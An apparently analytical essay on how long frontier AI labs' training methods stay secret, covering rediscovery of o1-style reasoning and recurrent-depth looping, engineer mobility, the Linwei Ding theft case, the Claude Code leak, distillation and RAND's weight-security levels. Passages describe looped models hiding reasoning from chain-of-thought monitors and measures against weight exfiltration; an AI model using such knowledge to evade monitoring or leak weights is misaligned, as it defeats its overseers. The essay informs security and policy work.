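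There is also some doubt about what the small projects reproduced. In June 2025, researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere trained a small mathematical model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were right. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Models from other families gained little or nothing. Many of the cheap reproductions used Qwen models, so part of their success may have come from abilities the models already had from Alibaba's training.

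### Why the gap was so short

Researchers at Stanford and Google showed in 2022 that a model could improve by training on whichever of its own explanations led to right answers, so that principle was public before OpenAI had a product to protect. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1.

Published research could also mislead competitors. In 2023 OpenAI itself published a paper recommending that developers reward each step of a solution, and after o1 came out, many outsiders guessed that it searched through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek's report on R1 listed both approaches as failures. In the autumn of 2024, a competitor could read about the right method, but only among several others that looked just as good.

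Independent discovery fits the timing as well. Moonshot AI published a similarly simple method on the same day as R1, also without step-by-step rewards or tree search. The previous November, the Allen Institute for AI had described reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers. That two or three groups developed similar methods at about the same time suggests that the method was easy to find. But all of them published after o1, so although they had no access to OpenAI's work, they knew that something like it had succeeded.

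OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using a third route, distillation from OpenAI's models. Distillation does not easily explain the reasoning itself, because R1-Zero learned only from whether its answers were right or wrong, and o1's chains of thought were hidden, which left little to copy. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its pretraining text, collected from the web, contained answers those models had written. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he could not be certain, but found other groups' replications fairly convincing evidence that pure reinforcement learning was enough. The Qwen result weakens that evidence a little, because outsiders don't know what the Qwen models were trained on either.

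Knowing that a model like o1 was possible seems to have helped other groups a good deal. GRPO had been public for seven months when o1 appeared, and no one had shown a similar model in that time, but several groups did so in the next four months. The main rival explanation is that pretrained models had improved. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning had failed on its smaller models and worked on larger ones, and it finished the large model behind R1 only in December 2024. It might have built R1 by early 2025 without any hint from OpenAI.

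In a second case, OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Neither company explained its method in any detail. In late November DeepSeek released an open-weight model that it said met the same standard, and described how it had trained one model to grade proofs and another to write them. The gap was again a little over four months, though DeepSeek was the imitator in both cases and the problems were of much the same kind.

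### What the open-weight lag can and cannot show

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough check on how long methods stay secret. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones, on an index that combines many benchmarks. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, by then the source of most leading open weights, had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023. Both estimates predate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of models whose developers trained with them in mind. Still, a lag of only three to seven months would be hard to explain if closed developers regularly had indispensable methods to themselves for years.

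The time competitors take to match a capability can be shorter or longer than the time the method behind it stays secret. A competitor can match a score before learning the method, by spending more on compute or by finding another method, as DeepSeek may have done with o1. It can also know the method but lack the computers to use it, in which case the lag continues after the secret is out. Measuring the lag from public release dates makes the comparison less exact, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

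A method can stay secret even after competitors match its results, as happened with long-context models. In February 2024 Google announced that Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens at once, several times more than its main competitors, but its technical report did not explain how. Eleven months later the Chinese company MiniMax published an open model with a context at least as long, using a form of attention that needs less computation, and Alibaba released two models that could each take in a million tokens. Google had lost most of its advantage, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether MiniMax and Alibaba had found Google's method or used different ones.

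The leading developers' data mixtures have probably stayed private longest. A better filter for web pages makes the next model somewhat better, but so do many other changes, so rivals see no striking result that would show them that any one change works. DeepMind similarly kept rivals from learning what a whole model could do by not disclosing Gopher for a year.

Cases like o1 are therefore a biased sample, because people mostly know about the secrets that came out. Suppose every secret has the same chance of coming out each month, the average lifetime is $m$ months, and outsiders look at the record $T$ months after the secrets began. The secrets that have come out by then lasted on average

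$$m - \frac{T}{e^{T/m} - 1}$$

months. With invented values of 36 months for $m$ and 24 for $T$, about half the secrets will have come out, after an average of just under 11 months. Someone who averaged the known cases would conclude that secrets last less than a year, when in fact they last three.

In medical trials, statisticians correct for this by also counting the patients who are still alive at the end, but nobody outside the companies can count the methods that are still secret. A second developer that finds a hidden method will often hide it too, so rediscovery can go unnoticed, which makes secrets seem to last longer than they do. The four-month figure is best read as an estimate for methods that a famous developer announces, that give a large visible gain, and whose principle is already partly public.

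### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* revealed on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique called recurrent depth. This was two days before the model launched, and OpenAI was not yet ready to discuss the technique. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) relayed that Astra used the technique only to a limited extent and that its chain of thought should stay readable.

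A transformer normally passes its calculations through a stack of layers once for every token. With recurrent depth, also called looping, it sends them through some of the same layers several times. If $a$ layers come before the loop, $b$ are inside it and $c$ come after, then with $t$ passes the calculation goes through

$$a + tb + c$$

layers, while the number of weights stays the same. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times, which makes it as deep as an ordinary model with eight.

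Researchers had been publishing this principle for eight years. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) credits the Universal Transformer of 2018 as the pioneer. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens and released the model, code and data. Looping more improved the model's scores on reasoning tests, up to the computing load of a model with 50 billion weights. In October 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* described models trained to choose how many passes each token needs. A month later, *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* showed how to convert a finished model into a looped one by continuing its pretraining, which avoids training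 a new model from scratch.

The drawbacks were public as well. Each extra pass takes time. A model also caches its calculations on earlier tokens, and a simple loop needs a separate cache for every pass, so three passes triple the cache memory for the looped layers. *LoopCoder-v2* (June 2026) warned that too many passes make such models impractical on devices with little memory.

The press report therefore told competitors that OpenAI had thought looping worth using in a flagship model, but nothing about how looping works. No experiment with 3.5 billion weights could have shown them that. The report was evidence that looping works at scale, and the previous section's evidence on small experiments suggests that this was the information most valuable to competitors.

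Pachocki himself then disclosed that the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and he promised to share more of the architecture later. He wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards unmonitorable models, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. Safety researchers were alarmed because companies read chains of thought to catch misbehaving agents, and calculations inside a loop leave no readable text. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, reports that several of them were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. A misleading rumour can convince competitors that a method works, and those who thought OpenAI had looped its model a hundred times might have tried to do the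 same.

Two other developers soon announced looped models. On 20 November, 80 days after the report, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for every token. The Chinese company Z.ai followed three days later with its new flagship, GLM-5.4 (Willison, *GLM-5.4*, 2026).

Nothing public shows that the report prompted either model, so it is unclear whether the method was really secret for 80 days. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* repeated a claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already discussed the technique. FaceMind, a Chinese start-up, had submitted a paper on looped models of physical environments in June, according to 新浪网's promotional article *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026). Z.ai says it tested its loop at four model sizes, up to 750 billion weights, and it may well have begun before September.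 So much had been published that several companies could have reached the same idea from the same papers.

Z.ai also disclosed a good deal of engineering detail, which *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes. Looped models trained from scratch had tended to do worse than ordinary ones on the same budget, so Z.ai converted an existing model by training it further. The first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once, so the model performs 106 layers of calculation with 78 layers of weights. At first, the numbers inside the model grew from pass to pass until the later layers received inputs unlike any they had trained on, so Z.ai added a gate that decides, for each token and each pass, how much of the new result to keep. To save memory, the second pass reuses the first pass's cache and adds a small one of its own, which covers only 128 tokens in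 the company's diagram.

On a test model with 30 billion weights, the looped version scored 30.4% on the 2025 AIME, against 19.2% without the loop, and 56.3% against 47.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The looped version also used about 10% more training compute, so the loop may not account for all of the improvement. Z.ai claims that the full model matches ordinary ones three or four times its size, but Maier points out that the company published no benchmark scores for it. Competitors have learned how Z.ai made looping stable, but they still don't know how much it improves performance at full scale.

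Two amateur-scale attempts suggest that the details of looping matter. In October 2026 Digisensus, a small Lithuanian firm, ran some middle layers of two open Qwen models two or three times without any retraining, as a recent paper had proposed. Its report, *Looping Transformers on Top Open-Source Models*, covers dozens of settings, none of which improved the score on a broad knowledge test by more than chance. In December Titus (2026), in *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, claimed much better results from a newer Qwen model after training a small 22.8-megabyte add-on to manage the loop. By his account, the model's score on a programming benchmark rose from 48.3% to 66.7%. Nobody has checked this independently, and his reported 6.7-point gain on the 2024 AIME amounts to two more problems out of 30. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but both results fit Z.ai's experience that a model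 has to learn to use its loop.

### AI systems as discoverers

The discussion so far has assumed that people do the rediscovering. Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, argued in a talk published on 13 November 2026 that secrecy will become a less effective defence. HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*, a short Japanese summary, explains that once AI automates scientific research, a competitor need not steal a secret, because its own AI can work out the same technology. The summary adds that AI systems have already reached unpublished scientific findings by themselves.

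Mathematics gives some idea of how that might look. In September, Willison (2026) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that even a rumour of someone working on a problem could now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. It used to take a result to show that a problem could be solved, but on Tao's account a hint that a capable person finds it promising may now be enough, because it has become so easy to try.

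Pachocki remarked that people missed simple insights in deep learning for years. If people can overlook a three-sentence idea for that long, a developer that finds one could keep it secret for years by saying nothing, with no engineering detail to guard. But a tireless automated researcher should also be good at finding simple ideas that people have overlooked. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before one model began solving them in quick succession, and Pachocki bases his forecast of an avalanche in pretraining on that experience. Paul Christiano, who invented some of the methods behind ChatGPT, similarly expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

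There is less evidence from pretraining. OpenAI's loss figures improved sharply in 2026, and Pachocki attributed most of that to long-running research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, but he said AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Mathematics research is also easier to automate than pretraining research, because an AI can check a proof without a large training run.

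Achiam's argument also depends on the competitor having an AI as good as the one that made the discovery. A handful of companies own the strongest research models and can use them internally before anyone else. Researchers at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, warned in April 2025 that a company could use such models to automate its own research and pull ahead without outsiders noticing.

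Suppose the leader's internal model finds a hidden insight in January, and competitors won't have an equally capable model until July. Unless a person finds it or someone leaks it, the insight stays secret for at least six months. If the leader uses it to build a better model in the meantime, competitors will be further behind when they start on the next one. But if the leader sells access to its best model in March, every customer with enough compute can look for the same insight four months earlier.

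## How does engineering knowledge leave a laboratory?

A competitor that can't rediscover a secret method may still get it from someone who has it. Engineers change jobs, thieves copy documents, companies accidentally publish files, and customers train their own models on the answers they buy from a lab's model. What the competitor gains depends a good deal on which of these happens.

### Engineers who change jobs

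Most of the leading American developers have their main offices in California, where a contract that stops someone from joining a competitor is void, so an engineer can move directly from OpenAI to Meta. The rule dates from 1872, and since January 2024 it has also covered contracts signed in other states. California's courts have refused to make an exception for people whose new job would inevitably draw on what they learned in the old one.

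Departing engineers can't legally take trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner has made a reasonable effort to protect. A file of training settings would normally qualify, but a feel for when a training run is going wrong would not, since the law treats it as general skill. Engineers can therefore legally take tacit knowledge to a new employer. They probably take some of the recipe too, because they remember which data filters helped and which ideas failed, and a former employer would find it hard to prove where a good guess came from.

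The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that Silicon Valley overtook the computer industry around Boston partly because workers could move freely between employers. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, whereas Massachusetts did. In 2006 Bruce Fallick and two colleagues found that computer workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley and other Californian computer centres than in those outside the state. Californians in other industries moved no more often than workers elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

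British law gives departing employees less freedom. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has paid some departing staff to stay out of work for up to a year, Business Insider reported in April 2025. If a method gives an advantage for only a few months, as OpenAI's lead with o1 suggests, a year is long enough for much of what the person knows to become outdated.

Anthropic's first year gives some idea of what engineers can do with knowledge they take from a previous employer. Its founders left OpenAI in early 2021 and included Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. By December they had described a model with 52 billion weights. EleutherAI's volunteers had the same paper but nobody who had built GPT-3, and they reached 20 billion weights two months later. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of experience, because Anthropic had also raised more than $100 million, while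 EleutherAI relied on donated computers.

In the summer of 2025, after its latest models had disappointed, Meta set up a new laboratory and recruited a team of researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive disputed how common such offers were. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, told colleagues he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", according to Wired. In his announcement, Mark Zuckerberg credited one recruit with pioneering reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the basis of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had published a method of that kind five months earlier, so Meta was presumably paying for the judgement needed to make it work and develop it further.

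Some companies have sued because they believed a departing employee took files. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of copying confidential material about its Grok models. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, which had roughly the same effect as a non-compete clause while the order lasted. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that it was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. A judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because xAI had described its former employees' actions but very little that OpenAI itself did.

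### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI engineering knowledge happened at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips and network cards, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer.

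Ding had taken written instructions, more for the infrastructure used to train models than for any particular model. While still at Google, he founded a company in China called Zhisuan. In one document, the company claimed that it had experience with Google's platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. That was optimistic, because Google's chips are made to order in specialised factories, and the engineers who keep the clusters running had stayed at Google. Ding was offering investors his own experience along with the files he had taken, which suggests that he didn't expect the files to be enough.

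In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Linwei Ding's seven espionage convictions. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that espionage requires a link to a foreign state. Prosecutors had shown Ding's ties to Chinese companies but had not proved that he meant to help the Chinese government. They still asked for nearly six years in prison on the theft counts, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year minus a day. That was still above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

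This is a fairly weak deterrent. More than four years passed between the first copied file and the sentence, and Google discovered most of the copying only around the time Ding resigned. Punishing the thief also doesn't erase what anyone has learned from the documents.

### Mistakes and break-ins

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding agent, along with a routine update. The company blamed human error in packaging and said the mistake had exposed no customer data. Anthropic demanded that websites take down the copies, but programmers had already spread them widely. Within a day or so, someone had posted a version rewritten in another programming language.

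The code was for the program that surrounds the model and controls what the model sees, which tools it can use, and what happens when a step fails. Competitors could therefore read much of how a successful product was built, including features that Anthropic had not yet released. They did not get the weights or learn anything about how Anthropic trains its models. That same week, outsiders also learned that Anthropic had an unreleased model called Mythos, larger than any it had on sale, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #162*. From this second leak, rivals learned that a bigger model was possible and worth building.

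Intruders have broken into AI companies' internal communications. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details of employees' posts about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #192* that in the autumn of 2026 security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, the chat service on which both Anthropic and OpenAI do most of their daily work, but did no major damage.

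A laboratory's internal chat may be worth more to a competitor than its finished documents. People use it to ask why a run has stalled, and colleagues reply with what they tried last time, so the archive holds something close to tacit knowledge in written form. By contrast, the members of an online forum who got unauthorised access to Mythos in April, which Mowshowitz listed in *AI #165*, could use the finished model but learn little about how Anthropic had made it.

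### Training on a rival's answers

A paying customer can also learn something from a model's behaviour, and can do so on a large scale by distillation. The customer sends the model many questions and trains another model, the student, on the answers. If $x$ is a question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, training lowers

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

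where $p_S$ is the probability that the student gives to each token. This is the ordinary next-token loss from pretraining, with the other model's answers as the text. Nothing in it depends on how the other developer chose its data or trained its model. Distillation therefore carries behaviour, and leaves the recipe where it was.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for some 13 million, which concentrated on coding agents, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. In September Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million exchanges.

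Even these quantities are small compared with a pretraining dataset. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 3. That is too little to pretrain a large model but plenty for later training, given that Stanford's s1 project got useful reasoning from 1,000 worked answers. A developer that relies on distillation therefore still needs a strong pretrained model of its own.

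The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation lets the Chinese companies recover perhaps 6.5 of those months, according to the estimate, which was reported by ChinaTalk and relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models. The figure may be too high for an outsider distilling Claude, because DeepSeek was copying its own model and could use its complete reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI hide from their customers.

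Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but can't bring them level with it.

The accusations drew some scorn. Musk replied that Anthropic had itself taken training data on a massive scale. The state-owned China Daily ran a commentary headlined *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) notes that distillation is fairly common in the industry, although the Trump administration regards large-scale efforts by Chinese companies as adversarial and has threatened sanctions. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, and it holds the account records that outsiders would need to check its figures.

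Developers have begun to make distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning helps less with coding agents. Much of an agent's work happens on the customer's own computer, so the customer has to see the files it edits and the tests it runs. Another developer can train on those actions and use the tests to tell which ones worked.

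### Ideas and large files

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the race to build AI that matches human experts. OpenAI had fired him two months earlier for leaking information. He said that he had shared a harmless planning document and that OpenAI fired him partly because of his warnings about security. *Situational Awareness* argued that a country could lose its lead in AI by losing either model weights or algorithmic secrets, and that the secrets mattered more in the near term. A thief could apply a more efficient training method to every later model, whereas stolen weights would provide only one. Aschenbrenner thought that a few years' worth of such methods could provide the same advantage as a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger.

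He also thought the secrets were very poorly guarded. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important ones, the companies hardly checked anyone's background, and researchers talked about their work at parties in San Francisco. He expected the companies to leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

At the threefold yearly saving discussed earlier, a tenfold advantage would take about two years of undisclosed progress and a hundredfold one about four. Developers would have to keep nearly everything they learned in that time from leaking or being rediscovered, yet o1's lead lasted four months without any known theft. So the top of Aschenbrenner's range looks too high. His forecast of a leak is hard to judge. Nobody has publicly documented one of the kind he meant, but a successful theft would probably stay secret.

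About a week earlier, RAND, an American research organisation, had published a detailed study of the other asset, model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways an attacker could get at them and defines five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

| RAND security level | Attackers it should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
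| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

Nevo and colleagues thought no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that getting there would take years and government help. They focused on weights because a thief who has them doesn't need the data, computing and research that went into them. Among other measures, they recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people and programs access to them.

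These measures work because weights are very large and hardly anyone needs to read them. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. If a developer limits outgoing traffic from its secure machines to one megabyte a second, copying them out takes more than 11 days. Anthropic adopted such a limit in May 2025 and said that the size of the weights gave defenders an advantage.

Five hundred words describing a training method take up about three kilobytes. Even with the limit on outgoing data, they would leave in three thousandths of a second, and an employee can simply remember them instead. People also have to know a method before they can use it, whereas a computer can run a model whose weights no human ever opens. A company that finds a stolen copy of its weights can recognise it, but if a competitor starts using the same method, the company may never know whether someone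 leaked it.

Companies can sometimes keep valuable ideas secret. Aschenbrenner pointed to trading firms, which stay ahead for years even though an hour's conversation could reveal much of what makes them money. But trading firms can be small, and they don't need to publish anything to attract staff or impress customers. Many also require departing employees to take a long paid break before joining a competitor, which AI developers in California can't do.

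In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposes five principles for American legislation, including mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. The tests would include attempts to get past a company's protections for its weights and algorithmic secrets, according to a summary in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary otherwise hostile to him. His measures on China also include protecting weights and confidential algorithmic information, along with stricter action against distillation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

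He reasons that a bigger lead would let democracies slow down for safety without falling behind. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian writes that nobody she asked in Washington could tell her how big the lead would have to be. An outside test of the defences around weights can have a clear result, because the testers either get the file or they don't. It is less obvious how they would test whether 300 engineers can keep what they know secret.

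### What protection costs inside a company

The usual way to prevent leaks is to tell fewer people. Wartime nuclear laboratories used compartments, groups within an organisation whose members may share a secret only with one another, and OpenAI used them for the work that became o1. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that staff could discuss such projects in shared offices only with colleagues who also had clearance for them.

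If each person who knows about a method has, to use invented numbers, a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year and a 5% chance of noticing a serious mistake in it, then telling fewer people makes a leak less likely but also makes it less likely that anyone will notice a mistake.

| People who know | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance that someone notices the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
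| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99% |

Cutting the group from 200 people to 20 makes a leak much less likely but leaves about a one-in-three chance that a serious mistake goes unnoticed. Real organisations do better if they keep the right 20, since the people closest to the work catch most errors. Choosing them is difficult because nobody knows beforehand where the mistake will be. For instance, the bug that made Hugging Face's team restart its training run had nothing to do with the ideas under test.

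Compartments also slow research directly. An engineer who can't see what another team has tried may spend a month on an idea that already failed there, even if that team kept a record of the failure.

Anthropic has recently disclosed some of the effort it puts into secrecy. It now requires its most sensitive training to run on clusters with tightly restricted access, and it is replacing outside software with its own where it can, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has moved dozens of technical staff to security and safety work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though critics quoted by HotAir suspect that it had simply missed its schedule. Some of this effort is for alignment, which is work on making models behave as intended,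 rather than for secrecy.

Secrecy also makes outside inspection harder. Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, but Mowshowitz observes that both have fallen short, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, and each evaluator with full access is one more person who knows it.

Secrecy and strict vetting also make hiring harder. Researchers like to publish, and someone who has spent three years on a compartmentalized project can't show the next employer what they did there. Strict vetting would shrink the supply of candidates. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that among top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A developer that turned away everyone with Chinese connections would lose a large part of the field, and some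 of those researchers would take their experience to its competitors.

### The layer that is hardest to take

Tacit knowledge spread across a team is the best protected kind of engineering knowledge. A thief could steal a company's code, documents and even model weights and still have nobody who knows what to do when the training loss suddenly rises. Distillation doesn't transfer this knowledge, and stolen files contain only the parts that somebody wrote down. One departing engineer takes only a fraction of it, which is why Meta set out to hire so many people at once.

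This protects a developer much better against foreign governments and criminals than against a rich competitor nearby, which can legally offer the whole team jobs. The protection may also weaken over time, because engineers who once fixed a failing run by talking in person now do it in chat, or give the problem to a coding agent that logs every step it tries. An intruder can copy those chats and logs.

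## What happened when other fields hid the details but not the principles?

Frontier developers have hidden their methods for only a few years, which is too short to show how long such secrets last. Physicists, biologists and cryptographers began keeping secrets much earlier, and historians and sociologists have since worked out what most of that secrecy achieved.

### Physicists try to keep quiet

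Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could split an atom and free two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms. After 80 doublings, $2^{80}$ atoms would have split, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that neutrons split uranium. After that, any nuclear physicist could ask whether the split freed extra neutrons.

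Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to keep the answer to themselves. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, and warned him that a chain reaction might lead to bombs. Szilard and Enrico Fermi soon found the spare neutrons in separate experiments and held back their papers. Joliot's team published in *Nature* on 18 March. When Szilard's friends cabled Paris two weeks later to propose a joint embargo, Joliot replied that the American press had already reported similar work. The New York groups then published too.

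On 22 April the French team added an estimate of 3.5 free neutrons per split atom (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to government offices in Berlin about the uses of uranium. Szilard's embargo failed because several laboratories could answer the question with equipment they already owned, and one team's refusal to take part made everyone else's silence pointless.

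A second attempt at secrecy went better, helped by the war. From 1940 American journals sent papers on uranium to a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit, and authors agreed to delay publication if the committee asked. Louis Turner of Princeton had written a paper suggesting that ordinary uranium could be turned into a new element that would also split, and it wasn't published until 1946.

But readers could notice the missing papers. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, looked through foreign journals for reactions to one of his discoveries and found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. This is a precedent for Bostrom's worry that an adversary may learn from secrecy itself, although Soviet spies had already sent Moscow better evidence.

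### The graphite measurement

The best-known result that physicists held back was a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi and Herbert Anderson made it in 1940 and found that pure graphite would work as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish.

The following January Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water, which it could get only from one plant in Norway and never in sufficient quantity. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites Arvin Quist, who wrote a history of classification for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Quist thought the German effort might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American figure. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical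 physicists at Los Alamos, also considered Bothe's mistake very important.

The historian Mark Walker gives a different account. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities such as boron could explain Bothe's result, and told the army. According to Walker, army officials understood that purer graphite might work but judged it more expensive than Norwegian heavy water. If Walker is right, the Germans already had the information and would have learned little from the withheld paper except that somebody else had found the purification worthwhile.

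Walker's account is probably safer to rely on, because it draws on what the army knew as well as what Bothe believed. Even so, a published American figure could have changed the army's calculation, because officials judge an expensive option differently once they know it works. The figure alone would not have given Germany a bomb. The United States spent about $2 billion on its project and employed more than 100,000 people at the peak. The German army decided in 1942 that nuclear weapons would come too late for the war and gave up control of the research.

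The Americans had avoided Bothe's problem partly because Szilard asked the staff of a graphite manufacturer whether their product contained boron, learned that it did, and pressed for a purer grade. The secret could be stated in two sentences, but a physicist would only have looked for it if he already suspected the graphite rather than the theory.

### From a design to a bomb

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released a history of the atomic bomb project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to make clear what its scientists could and could not discuss. The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission, described plutonium production in graphite reactors, and named the methods used to separate uranium isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights). It left out most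 of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. It also left out implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives, which the Nagasaki bomb had used.

People who knew both the principles and the details deliberately chose to release the principles and withhold the details. But the release still revealed more than principles. The Americans had tried several ways of separating isotopes without knowing which would succeed, and Soviet readers now knew which ones had. The Soviet government soon printed about 30,000 copies of a translation.

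The engineering detail that Smyth left out had already leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before anyone had tested it. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy in August 1949. Even with the stolen design, excellent physicists and a nearly unlimited budget, it needed four years, much of which it spent finding uranium and building the plants to turn it into plutonium. The historian David Holloway thinks it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spying, which would mean the design saved two or three years.

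British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain did not need to steal information from it. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut them off from American help. The government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and a team led by William Penney, who had also worked at Los Alamos, tested one more than five years later, in October 1952.

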